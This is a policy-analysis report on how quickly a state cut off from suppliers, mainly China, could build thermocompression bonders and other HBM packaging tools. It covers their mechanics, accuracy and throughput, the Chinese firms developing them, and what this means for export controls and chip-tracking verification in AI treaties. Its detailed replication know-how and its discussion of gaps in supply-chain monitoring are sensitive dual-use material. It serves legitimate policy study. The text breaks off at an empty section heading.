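# How quickly a state cut off from suppliers could build its own chip-packaging tools

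## What packaging tools do in an AI chip, and why it matters who can build them

Packaging is the last stage of chip manufacturing. After a fabrication plant prints circuits onto a round silicon wafer, packaging firms cut the wafer into single chips, called dies, connect the dies to one another, and enclose them so they can be mounted on a circuit board. AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, depend on this stage more than most chips do because each accelerator combines several chips, with stacks of memory packed tightly beside a processor. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of dies of DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory, stacked and connected vertically. HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

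The machines that thin, cut, stack and mount these dies come from a few companies in South Korea, Japan, Singapore, the United States and the Netherlands. If those companies stopped selling to a country, most importantly China, that country would have to build the machines itself. How long that would take matters for export policy and, more speculatively, for proposed AI treaties that would rely on outsiders noticing undeclared chip production.

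### From wafers to a finished package

The work starts before the memory wafer is complete. Every die in a stack except the top one needs through-silicon vias (TSVs), copper-filled holes that carry signals and power upward. According to Hsu (2025) of the market researcher TrendForce, all HBM suppliers use the "via-middle" method, in which the holes are made after the transistors but before the upper layers of wiring. An etcher bores into the silicon, deposition tools line the hole, and a plating machine fills it with copper. *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* (An and Zhao, 2026) describes vias less than 3 micrometres wide and more than ten times as deep as they are wide. An and Zhao both work for Applied Materials, an American company that sells the plating machines. After plating, a polisher levels the surface, and further plating adds microbumps, tiny solder-tipped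 posts that later join one die to the next.

These via tools are the main bottleneck when a memory maker converts ordinary DRAM lines to HBM (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*), and the industry now quotes its HBM capacity in terms of TSV capacity. A state without via etchers could not make HBM, however good its bonders were.

The wafer must then be thinned, because the newest stacks, with up to sixteen memory dies on a base die, can be no taller than 775 micrometres, the thickness of one ordinary wafer. A temporary bonder fixes the wafer to a carrier for support, a grinder removes most of the silicon from the back, and another etch exposes the buried ends of the vias. Hsu puts each memory die in a sixteen-high stack at 20 to 25 micrometres thick, with a gap of about 5 micrometres between dies. Once the wafer is off its carrier, a dicing machine cuts it into separate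 dies.

A die bonder then stacks the dies, picking up each one, aligning it over the one below and attaching it. The usual machine is a thermocompression bonder, which joins the bumps with controlled heat and force. SK hynix, the South Korean company that leads the HBM market, melts the solder for the whole stack in one batch instead of finishing each joint in turn, though Hsu notes that it too adopted thermocompression bonding for its twelve-high products. A newer machine, the hybrid bonder, uses no bumps. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) describes the process as polishing two surfaces of copper and insulator extremely flat, cleaning and activating them, aligning them to better than a micrometre, bringing them into contact so that the insulators stick, and heating them until the copper joins as well. HBM makers still use bumps in volume production and regard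 hybrid bonding as the route to taller stacks.

SK hynix tests each finished stack before it goes any further, because a bad one would waste an expensive package. A bonder is used again to place the good stacks on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring, next to the processor die, which comes from its own logic wafer. Patel and colleagues explain that the interposer is necessary because more than a thousand wires run between a processor and a single stack of HBM3E, the generation before the current HBM4, and no circuit board can carry wiring that dense. An HBM4 stack has more than 20,000 vias and 16,148 microbumps on a base of 12.8 by 11 millimetres, according to SK hynix figures reported in ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Finally, the packaging firm mounts the loaded interposer on a substrate that connects it to the board.

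The order of these steps is public knowledge. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization*, a paper from 2021, describes a small HBM-like stack that a research team built to inspect with X-rays. The team attached its wafers to carriers, thinned them to 50 micrometres, diced the memory wafer and stacked the dies by thermocompression on bumps 40 micrometres apart. It then looked for voids, misalignment and solder that had failed to wet. The dies were twice as thick as those in a modern stack and the team needed only samples, so its work is weak evidence about commercial production. A state cut off from suppliers would lack machines that carry out these steps quickly, all day, with very few failures.

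### Who makes the machines

| Step | Machine | Main foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting vias | Etcher | Lam Research (United States) |
| Filling vias, forming bumps | Plating machine | Applied Materials (United States) |
| Flattening surfaces | Polisher | Applied Materials (United States), Ebara (Japan) |
| Checking bumps | Optical inspection tool | Camtek (Israel), Onto Innovation (United States) |
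| Thinning and dicing | Grinder, dicing saw | Disco (Japan) |
| Stacking, mounting on the interposer | Thermocompression bonder | Hanmi Semiconductor, Hanwha Semitech (South Korea), ASMPT (Singapore), Besi (Netherlands) |
| Bump-free stacking | Hybrid bonder | Besi (Netherlands), Applied Materials (United States) |

The evidence for these companies' roles varies in quality. Patel and colleagues cover the bonders and inspection tools in some detail. The source for Lam's and Disco's roles in HBM is an unsigned online guide, The Machine Behind AI. The source for Ebara is the Substack writer Damnang, who thinks Applied Materials is well ahead in polishing for hybrid bonding.

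Hanmi has had a near monopoly on the bonders used in current HBM production, and until autumn 2024 it supplied every one that SK hynix used. When SK hynix placed a large order with Hanwha, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's plants. Patel and colleagues estimated that without them, within months, if not weeks, SK hynix would have been unable to ship its main products. The engineers came back after SK hynix placed a small order with Hanmi. A cut-off would therefore disrupt production well before the existing machines wore out, because they need the supplier's engineers to keep running.

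The same episode suggests that Hanmi dominates partly because it bet early on thermocompression bonders for HBM, while Besi and ASMPT, the leaders in the wider bonder market, ignored them. A state thinking of copying the machine would care a great deal whether other companies were unable to make it or just hadn't tried.

According to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a summary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, the United States requires licences for sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking tools, of any equipment bound for blacklisted firms such as Huawei, and of tools meant for making advanced AI chips or chipmaking equipment. The summary adds that these rules also cover many foreign tools that rely on American technology. In December 2024 the United States extended the controls to HBM and related tooling, but AI Frontiers notes that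 it exempted firms based in Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries from its rule on foreign-made tools and left out equipment for hybrid bonding.

### Why treaty proposals watch chip production

A treaty limiting AI development would need a way for each side to check the other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find and can split one large training run among many sites. Chips are easier to track because they have to come through a narrow supply chain. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses inspections on HBM, logic chips, testing and packaging. It restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more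 tightly than sales of chips, because a chip is useful for a few years while the equipment can keep producing chips for many more. Such inspections are one verification layer, meaning one of several independent ways for the parties to confirm that nobody is making undeclared AI chips, and a cheater would have to evade all of them.

If only a handful of firms sell the bonders that HBM requires, their orders and service visits could give monitors an additional, rough indication of where HBM can be made. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes control of equipment among its measures. When these proposals name a machine, though, it is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanner, which prints the finest circuit patterns and is made only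 by the Dutch company ASML. Scher and colleagues call the supply chain "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate". That is a fair description of EUV scanners, but it may not be true of packaging tools.

### A bonder beside an EUV scanner

Packaging tools are mechanically much simpler than EUV scanners, so a determined state might copy them. A treaty that relied on watching foreign toolmakers would then miss whatever the state built with its own machines. IAPS judges that China has matched foreign equipment only in "simpler applications such as packaging and testing chips". Most packaging and testing work is far less demanding than stacking HBM, so this judgement does not settle whether China can match Hanmi.

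Bonders differ most clearly from lithography scanners in price. A thermocompression bonder costs about 3 billion won ($2 million), The Korea Times (2026) reported. ASML's newest scanner, the EXE:5200B, costs about $380 million according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, or nearly two hundred times as much. Hybrid bonders fall in between, but much closer to thermocompression bonders. TrendForce cites Hanmi's chairman, Kwak Dong-shin, as saying they cost more than 10 billion won each, though he had a commercial interest in making the rival technology sound expensive.

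Part counts are harder to compare because there seems to be no public count for a bonder. An EUV scanner has more than 100,000 components, and ASML draws on over 5,000 suppliers, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026). A bonder's price suggests that it has fewer parts. If a $2 million machine had 100,000 parts, they would have to average under $20 each, because the price also covers assembly and profit, and precision parts are rarely that cheap. Delivery times also suggest that a bonder is simpler. ASML's EXE:5200B scanner weighs 150 tonnes, arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble on site. In June 2026, Hanmi took an order from SK hynix for what was probably fifteen bonders and agreed to deliver them by early September.

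An EUV scanner is roughly a thousand times more precise than a bonder needs to be. Patel and colleagues say that with vias around 40 micrometres apart, a bonder needs an alignment accuracy of a few micrometres, or somewhat under one in the hardest cases. A scanner's equivalent measure is overlay, the error between one printed layer and the layer beneath it. Van Gerven reported in *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* that ASML's standard EUV model achieves 0.9 nanometres. The EXE:5200B achieves 0.7. The comparison is imperfect because a scanner projects light without touching the wafer, whereas a bonder has to hold its alignment while it presses and heats a thin piece of silicon that tends to curl. TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet Pulse, describes alignment and thermal control as significant barriers to entry.

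ASML says it spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing EUV lithography. The evidence above suggests that a bonder should take far less time and money, but it could still take one year or eight, and that difference matters for a treaty.

### Four milestones

The claim that a country "has" its own bonder can mean several things. Confusing them leads to wrong estimates of replication time, so it helps to distinguish four milestones.

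A *working prototype* is a machine that has done the job to the intended accuracy, if only in its maker's own workshop.

A *qualified tool* is one that has satisfied a customer. The buyer first runs acceptance tests to check that the delivered machine meets its contract for performance, accuracy and throughput under factory-like conditions, as Bits&Chips' *Intel begins acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* explains. Qualification then establishes whether products made on the tool are good enough to sell. Manufacturers sometimes start production before they know this, which the industry calls risk production. Even an established toolmaker can have trouble at this stage. Bonders that SK hynix ordered from ASMPT in late 2024 did not work for its twelve-high HBM3E. About a year later, SK hynix ordered seven more from ASMPT for HBM4, according to TrendForce (2025).

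A *fleet large enough to matter* means dozens of machines at least, and more likely hundreds. TrendForce expected SK hynix to order roughly a hundred bonders in a single round for HBM4, and reported an order of around fifty from Micron, the American memory maker. Money would hardly be the obstacle, since a hundred bonders at 4 billion won apiece, the price of a recent two-headed model, cost less than one of ASML's EXE:5200B scanners. The difficulty is building a hundred that behave alike and keep running. ASML's newest scanners had already met their main specifications when *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reported that the fleet was available for work only 84 per cent of the time in July, short of the 90 per cent ASML wanted before high-volume use.

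*Volume production at acceptable yield* comes last. Yield is the share of units that work, and small faults matter more in a stack because one bad joint can ruin every die in it. In the simplest model, which Patel and colleagues use, the yield of the stack is the yield of one bond raised to the power of the number of bonds. At 99 per cent per bond, a stack with eight bonds works 92 per cent of the time and one with twelve about 89 per cent. At 95 per cent per bond, the twelve-bond stack works only about 54 per cent of the time. The lowest acceptable yield depends on who is paying. SK hynix and Micron accept yields well below those of their ordinary memory because HBM sells for so much, and a government that could not buy HBM abroad might accept much lower yields still. For a treaty, the replication time that matters runs from the loss of foreign supply to this fourth milestone.

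## How a thermocompression bonder works and what a copy must match

A sixteen-high stack needs sixteen good bonds in a row, so a bonder has to repeat one short cycle thousands of times a day with almost no variation. *High Productivity Thermo-Compression Flip Chip Bonding*, a 2014 paper by Colosimo, Clauberg and other engineers at the toolmaker Kulicke & Soffa, describes that cycle phase by phase. Bonders have since become faster and more accurate, but the basic steps are the same.

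### One bond, step by step

The machine first picks a die off the sticky tape that holds the diced wafer together. An ejector pushes the die up from below and a pick tool lifts it. On Besi's older *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, a flip arm then turns the die over and hands it to the bond head, the heated part that carries it for the rest of the cycle. Thin dies can crack during this handling, and *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016), a set of Kulicke & Soffa slides, lists crack detection among the bonder's functions. Every handover can also shift or rotate the die. The machine that Colosimo and colleagues describe has only one handover, from the pick tool to the bond head.

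Two cameras then locate the die and its target. One points up at the die and the other down at the stack, and the machine calculates how far to move and turn the die so that the two patterns match. Neither camera sees both surfaces, so the calculation depends on the exact position of one camera relative to the other. If the frame between them warms and expands, the die lands in the wrong place even when both images are perfect. Steel grows by about 1.2 micrometres per 100 millimetres for every degree it warms, and the total permitted error is only a micrometre or two. A laboratory bonder can avoid this problem. The one described in the Stanford Nanofabrication Facility's *operating instructions finetech bonder* has a beam splitter that overlays the images of the die and the substrate, so the misalignment is directly visible.

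A small rotation of the die barely moves its centre but shifts each corner by the angle in radians times the corner's distance from the centre. The base of an HBM4 stack measures 12.8 by 11 millimetres, so its corners are 8.4 millimetres from the centre, and a rotation of 0.01 degrees shifts them by about 1.5 micrometres. *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, a 2026 white paper by ASMPT's chief scientific officer, Eitan, gives 0.01 degrees as the angular accuracy of the company's FIREBIRD bonder for larger dies.

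The head now drops quickly, slows near the stack and touches it. In Kulicke & Soffa's 2016 design, a voice coil, the type of motor that moves a loudspeaker cone, drives this vertical axis. If the die is tilted, one edge lands first and the die may slide. It may also slide if the machine presses off-centre, a weakness Colosimo and colleagues see in most rival designs. Tilt also makes the gap between dies uneven. Besi's older bonder allows up to 2 micrometres of tilt over 10 millimetres, a large share of the roughly 5-micrometre gap in a sixteen-high stack. Its newer *9800 TC next* keeps tilt below 1 micrometre.

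The head then has to heat quickly and evenly to roughly 280°C to melt the solder. Colosimo and colleagues heated theirs at 200 degrees per second while keeping a die within 5 degrees of the intended temperature during the climb and within 2 degrees at the peak. Fast heating saves time and also protects the joints. When the team stacked four thin dies with nothing filling the gaps, heating at close to 200 degrees per second gave good joints in every layer. At about 100 degrees per second, some solder in the lower layers melted again whenever the top layer bonded properly.

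Even a perfectly uniform heater doesn't heat every joint equally. In the team's simulation, two joints 50 micrometres apart differed by 20 degrees because one sat on a longer strip of copper, which drew more heat away. At the slower heating rate, the solder on the short strip stayed molten 420 milliseconds longer than the solder on the long one, giving it more time to run out of the joint. Faster heating cut the difference to 300 milliseconds.

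Once the solder is liquid, the die floats on it. Unless a film is holding the die, the machine has to stop pressing and keep the die at a fixed height, because too much pressure would squeeze the solder sideways. The head expands as it heats, so the height control has to correct for this. Kulicke & Soffa specified a resolution of 1 micrometre with this correction included.

Finally, air cools the head and the solder freezes. In the process without film, the head can release the die at around 200°C and finish cooling on its way back for the next one. Releasing the die too early disturbs the joints.

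### Adding up the errors

Toolmakers usually quote placement accuracy at "three sigma". If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the target, 99.7 per cent of dies land within the quoted distance along each axis. Independent errors seldom all push the same way at once, so the total is smaller than their plain sum:

total error = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the cameras contribute 0.5 micrometres of error, the moving stage 0.5, thermal expansion 0.8 and sliding at touchdown 0.4. The total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 1.1 micrometres. Halving the thermal error would cut the total to about 0.9, while halving the sliding error would hardly change it. A toolmaker therefore gains little from excellent cameras if the machine's frame still drifts with temperature.

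The formula only works for errors that vary at random. If a badly calibrated camera puts every die 0.5 micrometres too far to the left, that offset adds in full to the random error, and the example machine could be off by about 1.6 micrometres on that side. *Thermo-compression Bonding Assembly Technology* (2023), a later set of Kulicke & Soffa slides, therefore includes both the average offset and the scatter in the error at the worst corner of a die.

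Kulicke & Soffa's specifications suggest that the errors hardest to remove arise during bonding itself. In 2015 the company specified an accuracy of 1 micrometre with glass test dies but 2 micrometres after an actual bond. If the additional errors are independent, bonding contributed √(2² − 1²), or about 1.7 micrometres, which is more than all the errors captured by the glass test. The company's target for the end of 2016 was 1.5 micrometres after bonding, which would reduce that contribution to about 1.1 micrometres. The split is rough because these figures are specifications rather than measurements. Still, a newcomer that had bought or copied good cameras and motors would probably have the larger part of the problem left to solve.

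### How fast a copy has to be

Throughput depends on how many heads the machine has and how long each takes:

dies per hour = 3,600 × number of heads ÷ cycle time in seconds

Kulicke & Soffa's 2016 slides give a cycle of 6.9 seconds for a process that dips each die in flux, a chemical that cleans the solder. At that speed, a machine with two heads bonds about 1,040 dies an hour. Printing the flux onto the substrate instead shortened the cycle to 4.8 seconds, or 1,500 dies an hour, largely because the head no longer had to cool to 80 degrees for each dip. Temperature changes take up most of the time in other processes too. In the company's example of bonding through a film, heating took 40 per cent of the cycle, cooling 31 per cent and alignment only 5 per cent.

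At 1,000 dies an hour, a bonder that never stopped or failed could build about 62 sixteen-high stacks an hour. The machines on the market in 2014 managed only 300 to 400 dies an hour with two heads, or around 20 such stacks. A state with no foreign supplier could make up for that by building three times as many of these relatively cheap machines. It could less easily accept a slow heater, at least for stacking without film, because slow heating damages the layers below.

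### Film or moulding compound

The narrow gaps between stacked dies need a filling that supports the joints and carries heat away. Eitan describes two ways to fill them, both already used in high-volume HBM production.

In thermocompression with non-conductive film, each die arrives with a soft film on its underside. The bonder pushes the bumps through the film, melts the solder and hardens the film, then repeats the process with the next die. In mass reflow with moulded underfill, SK hynix's batch method, the manufacturer melts all the joints at once, then fills the gaps with moulding compound, which also encases the stack.

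The film process needs a more capable bonder. The bonder must press hard enough to spread the film and follow a careful temperature curve so that the film flows into every gap before it sets. If the pick tool is too hot, the film softens and sticks to it. This long limited the temperature at handover to 80 degrees, until Kulicke & Soffa developed a way of handling the film at 150 and raised output from 1,236 to 1,726 dies an hour. Excess film can also creep over the edge of the die and foul the bond head. Colosimo and colleagues considered paste a serious problem for dies thinner than 100 micrometres, and found some creep even with film when dies were very thin. HBM dies are now far thinner than 100 micrometres. The film does keep thin dies flat and gives good control over the gap, but Eitan objects that it is slower, costs more and conducts heat less well.

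With mass reflow, the bonder mainly has to put each die in the right place and fix it there until the solder melts. Much of the difficulty moves to the later steps, because heating a whole stack at once makes it hard to prevent warping and keep the gaps even, and the compound has to fill gaps a few micrometres high without leaving bubbles. However, the finished stack sheds heat better. SK hynix is extending this method through Nvidia's Rubin generation of accelerators and leaving hybrid bonding to HBM5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

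For a state starting from scratch, mass reflow looks easier than thermocompression in terms of the bonder. It may not be easier overall, because the state would also need a suitable moulding compound and a reflow process that SK hynix has spent several product generations refining. The two routes also overlap, as in SK hynix's twelve-high stacks.

### Bonding without flux

Solder and copper form a thin layer of oxide in air, which stops the solder from joining properly. Flux removes the oxide but leaves a residue, which the manufacturer has to wash out before filling the gaps. Kulicke & Soffa's *K&S TCB 技術賦能先進封裝與異質整合* (2026) explains that washing is getting harder because gaps have shrunk below 30 micrometres while some dies have grown beyond 30 millimetres across. The cleaning liquid therefore has to travel a long way through a very thin slot. Flux also obscures the features that the cameras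 need to see.

One alternative is formic acid vapour, which a shroud around the bond head blows over the surfaces just before contact. The acid turns tin oxide into tin formate (a salt) and water vapour between 100 and 150°C. Above 150°C, the salt breaks down into clean tin, carbon dioxide and hydrogen. Eitan argues that the breakdown is not always complete and that leftover salt crystals can leave voids in the underfill. ASMPT instead uses a hydrogen plasma, whose only by-product is water vapour. The comparison is not neutral, because ASMPT sells the plasma system, and Kulicke & Soffa says its formic acid process is already in high-volume manufacturing. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Kulicke and Soffa Industries Expands Memory Interconnect Portfolio with ProMEM Suite Launch* reported that Kulicke & Soffa now offers memory makers both options.

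Either method makes the bonder harder to copy, because the bonder then needs a chamber that keeps oxygen below about 100 parts per million while a hot head moves in and out. The formic acid version also needs gas sensors and fire protection. Kulicke & Soffa, an experienced toolmaker with willing customers, needed nearly five years, from December 2017 to September 2022, to get its fluxless process ready for volume manufacturing, so a newcomer should not expect to add the feature quickly.

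A copied bonder may not have to support fluxless bonding. Eitan presents fluxless bonding as a successor to the processes that make HBM today, and the evidence from memory chips is a sixteen-high demonstration sample that ASMPT made with a major HBM supplier. Jo reports in The Investor, a Korean business site, that Hanwha Semitech is still developing its fluxless bonder. A state that wanted HBM4 or something slightly worse could start with a process that uses flux or film.

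### What the leading machines achieve

Published accuracy specifications are hard to compare. Besi measures accuracy by placing glass on glass at 150 degrees, without melting any solder. ASMPT (2026) quotes a figure for FIREBIRD without describing the test. Hanmi has 71.2 per cent of the market for HBM bonders, according to a TechInsights survey reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time at SEMICON* (2026). It promised "significantly improved" precision when it launched its HBM4 machine, the TC Bonder 4, but neither that announcement, as carried in Evertiq's *HANMI Semiconductor launches TC BONDER 4 for HBM4*, nor the later production notice gave a figure. The nearest substitute is *HANMI*, an undated list of the company's bonders from its distributor, DKSH.

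| Machine | Quoted placement accuracy | Test conditions | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besi 9800 TC next | 0.5 µm; 0.8 µm at the worst corner | Glass on glass, 150°C | Heats at over 400°C per second; up to 500 newtons of force; up to 2,500 dies an hour |
| Kulicke & Soffa APTURA | Under 1 µm | Unspecified | Dies up to 70 mm; up to 1,200 dies an hour without flux |
| ASMPT FIREBIRD | 2 µm | Unspecified | Up to 300 newtons of force; head reaches 400°C |
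| Hanmi models in the DKSH list | 2 µm; 1.5 µm as an option | Unspecified | Four bond heads on some models |

A copy would not need to match Besi's numbers, which are the most impressive, to make current HBM. Kulicke & Soffa's 2023 slides put the required accuracy at 2 micrometres for bumps 35 micrometres apart, 1.5 for bumps 25 apart and 0.8 for bumps 10 apart. ASMPT says FIREBIRD is "proven for 16-layer HBM stacks" at 2 micrometres, and that more than 500 of its thermocompression bonders are used in mass production worldwide. Eitan expects the next generation of equipment to improve on 0.8 micrometres.

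Kulicke & Soffa also specified a post-bond accuracy of two micrometres in 2015, so the accuracy that HBM4 requires is about a decade old. Die thickness has changed more. The 2015 machine handled dies thicker than 35 micrometres, whereas Besi's current one can handle dies thinner than 25. Picking up, flattening and evenly heating such thin dies is probably harder for anyone copying the machine than achieving two-micrometre accuracy.

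The height standard also helps. The standards body JEDEC relaxed the height limit to its present level, and Evertiq reported that this kept Hanmi's type of machine in use, although some in the industry had expected HBM4 to require hybrid bonding.

Leading toolmakers keep releasing new bonders, sometimes later than planned. Hanmi released the TC Bonder 4 as a prototype in May 2025 and scheduled full-scale supply for the second half of that year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Begins Production of 'TC Bonder 4' for HBM4*. The bonders that SK hynix ordered in June 2026 were already an upgraded version, the TC Bonder 4.5 Griffin, according to The Korea Times. In March 2026 Hanmi planned to launch a "Wide" bonder for larger HBM dies in the second half of the year, but by October it had delayed the launch to 2027, according to Chiang (2026), in *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide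 TC Bonder launch, expands 2.5D AI chip packaging*. A state replacing lost imports can ignore most of these upgrades, because it needs a bonder for the memory it can already make, and the 2025 model would be good enough for that.

### What taking a machine apart would reveal

If a state owned a foreign bonder, its engineers could dismantle it to learn the layout, the frame material, the make of the motors and cameras, and the shape of the heater. Some of this is already public. Kulicke & Soffa has published a floor plan of one of its bonders and explained which part moves along which axis. DKSH advertises the iron casting that Hanmi uses to reduce vibration.

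They would learn much less from the parts about how the maker got such even performance out of them. Colosimo and colleagues credit their heater's uniformity to careful modelling and to "innovative design and manufacturing techniques", which they don't explain. A dismantled heater would show where the heating elements run, but not which tolerances matter or how the factory achieved them. In later versions, operators can also set the centre of the head hotter or cooler than the edge, to suit the arrangement of bumps on a particular die. Those settings come from trials on the product. Colosimo and colleagues needed careful tuning of this kind to get good solder joints on long and short copper strips at once.

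Thermal compensation is harder still to copy by inspection. The controller has to correct for how far the frame and head shift as they warm up, and this varies from machine to machine. Even if the engineers extracted every correction from the foreign machine's memory, the numbers could be wrong for their copy, so they would need the procedure for measuring them again. Besi's older bonder has a temperature calibration station, accurate to 1 degree, with a sensor that technicians can carry between machines. It calibrates itself automatically so that a recipe developed on one bonder runs on the next. An engineer could find the station and sensor in a single machine but couldn't learn from it how closely a hundred machines agree after calibration.

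Engineers copying a bonder could learn more by running it before they took it apart. An infrared camera would record the temperature of the head, as it did for Colosimo and colleagues, and glass dies would show the placement error. Besi's current machine comes with software for viewing traces of each bond. The engineers could then test their own machine against these measurements. They would still need repeated experiments to write control software that produced the same behaviour with different parts.

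Hanwha's entry into the market suggests that a capable firm can do this work. It officially delivered a thermocompression bonder to customers in March 2025, and Jo reports that its SFM5 Expert model brought in more than 90 billion won that year. At Hanmi's usual price of about 3 billion won, that would be roughly thirty machines. It is debatable how much Hanwha worked out for itself, since TrendForce reported that Hanwha and Hanmi were in a patent dispute. Hanwha could also buy components on the world market. A state cut off from suppliers might find its own memory industry equally willing to buy its machines, but it would have far fewer parts to choose from.

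## Chinese makers of thermocompression bonders

Several Chinese machine makers are now attempting what Hanwha did. Three of them, PrecisioNext, Quick Intelligent and SBT Ultrasonic, have each announced a thermocompression bonder and found customers willing to try or order it. As of mid-2026, no public evidence shows that any of them has qualified one for stacking HBM.

A listed company's annual report is generally better evidence than a press release, which nobody has to check, because the company's directors are legally answerable for the report. But auditors and stock exchanges do not measure placement accuracy, so even the filings are more informative about orders, sales and spending than about how well a machine bonds.

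### PrecisioNext

PrecisioNext, whose legal name is Dongguan Precision Intelligent Technology, makes the boldest claims, but almost all the evidence for them comes from the company itself. According to *Dongguan Precision Intelligent Technology Co.,Ltd*, its entry in the directory of the chip industry association SEMI, the company joined SEMI in May 2020 and makes die bonders for integrated circuits, optical modules, tiny LEDs and sensors.

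PrecisioNext's thermocompression bonders are called Loong. In August 2025 the company announced, in EIN Presswire's *Domestic AI Chip Breakthrough* (2025), that a Loong machine had made test samples of a Chinese AI chip in a CoWoS-L package. CoWoS is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's process for mounting a processor and HBM on an interposer, and the L version uses small silicon bridges instead of one large slab. PrecisioNext called this a first for a Chinese bonder, but it named neither the customer nor the chip and gave no yield or number of samples. Without those figures, the test is evidence only of a working prototype. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of its packages work, a maker would need 59 in a row without a failure.

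The company claims a placement accuracy of ±1 micrometre but does not describe the test. It says the machine heats at 150 degrees per second and cools at 50. That heating rate is between the rate at which Kulicke & Soffa's four-die stack succeeded and the rate at which it failed, and is well below the 400 degrees per second that Besi quotes.

PrecisioNext also claims 25 per cent higher throughput than its "international peers", which is hard to reconcile with those heating and cooling rates. Heating the head from 80 to 280°C and cooling it again would take 5.3 seconds, so a machine with two heads could bond at most 1,350 dies an hour even if every other step took no time, compared with 2,500 for Besi's machine. The claim could still be true against a slower rival, or for a process in which the head stays warm between dies.

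Two months later PrecisioNext launched a fluxless model, the Loong Advance, which cleans the solder with formic acid. It places dies to within ±0.5 micrometres, according to the company's announcement, *PrecisioNext Launches New Generation Fluxless TCB Equipment* (Photonics Online, 2025). In August the company had been aiming for ±0.3. The launch alone is weak evidence that PrecisioNext's process is ready for volume manufacturing, since Kulicke & Soffa took nearly five years to get its fluxless process to that stage.

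By then PrecisioNext had made thermocompression prototypes for more than ten customers, again unnamed. It listed their fields as interposer packages, 3D packages and co-packaged optics, in which optical components share a package with a switch chip. The company mentions HBM only as a use for which it considers the machines suitable. The announcement also mentions volume supply to "the world's largest optical module manufacturer", but of the DA403, an ordinary high-precision die bonder.

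### Quick Intelligent

The best-documented prototype belongs to Quick Intelligent (快克智能), a Shanghai-listed maker of soldering equipment. Its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), states that the company has finished a thermocompression bonder and is running samples with several customers. The company intends the machine for HBM stacking, CoWoS and co-packaged optics. PrecisioNext had described itself as the only Chinese developer of a CoWoS-grade bonder, so that claim was either wrong or soon out of date.

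Quick's new thermocompression bonder has yet to sell as well as its other products. Its high-speed die bonder ships in volume to makers of power chips, including Chengdu Advanced Power Semiconductor. In 2025 the company sold 106 die-bonding and packaging machines of all types for 49 million yuan, an average of about 470,000 yuan ($65,000) each. Hanmi's thermocompression bonders cost around thirty times as much, so few if any of the 106 can have been machines of that kind.

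Quick spent 139 million yuan, roughly $20 million, on research and development (R&D) for all its products in 2025. Of its 408 R&D staff, 39 had a master's degree and, according to its own table, none had a doctorate. If its account of the prototype is accurate, a medium-sized company can reach the first milestone with part of a modest R&D budget.

### SBT Ultrasonic

SBT makes an unusual bonder that adds ultrasonic vibration to heat and pressure, so the surfaces rub together as they join. The company made its name in ultrasonic welding equipment for batteries and wiring, and its shares began trading on Shanghai's STAR Market in September 2022, according to 骄成超声's *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2022). In *盈利能力改善明显，26Q1业绩超预期高增，先进封装业务有望放量*, a broker's note on the company's results, 王, 丁 and colleagues (2026) report a formal customer order for the bonder and say that validation is going well. The bonder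 is therefore a little past a prototype but not yet a qualified tool.

At an investor briefing in May 2026, SBT's chairman, Zhou Hongjian, mentioned orders for the bonder and orders from leading Chinese memory makers in the same sentence, according to Xinhua's *Tackling Technologies, Researching New Products, Expanding Markets*. The memory makers, however, had ordered acoustic microscopes, which use sound to find hidden voids in a package. Neither Xinhua nor the brokers identify the bonder's buyers, give its accuracy or mention HBM as a use. Ultrasonic bonding may not suit HBM, because the die has to move sideways while thousands of bumps stay within a couple of micrometres of their targets.

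SBT wants to raise money from investors, partly for a 514-million-yuan (about $70 million) project to develop and build ultrasonic chip-packaging machines. The Shanghai exchange asked whether the figures were reasonable, and SBT's accountants replied in 容诚会计师事务所's *关于上海骄成超声波技术股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票申请文件的审核问询函的回复* (2026). The plan covers six types of machine, including the die bonder. SBT expects to sell 26 machines in the first year, 267 in the third and 630 a year from the sixth.

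A line for assembling die bonders accounts for only 6 million yuan of that budget, or less than $1 million, so the six-year ramp probably reflects how many customers SBT expects to win more than the cost of assembly capacity. The forecast may still be optimistic. Two earlier expansion projects had spent only about half their money by March 2026, and the exchange noted delays.

The budget also includes three ultrasonic thermocompression bonders for SBT's own laboratory, at 3.5 million yuan (about $500,000) each, a quarter of the price of a Hanmi machine. Chinese machines are often cheaper than foreign ones, but a gap that wide suggests a simpler tool.

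### Microview and the makers of ordinary die bonders

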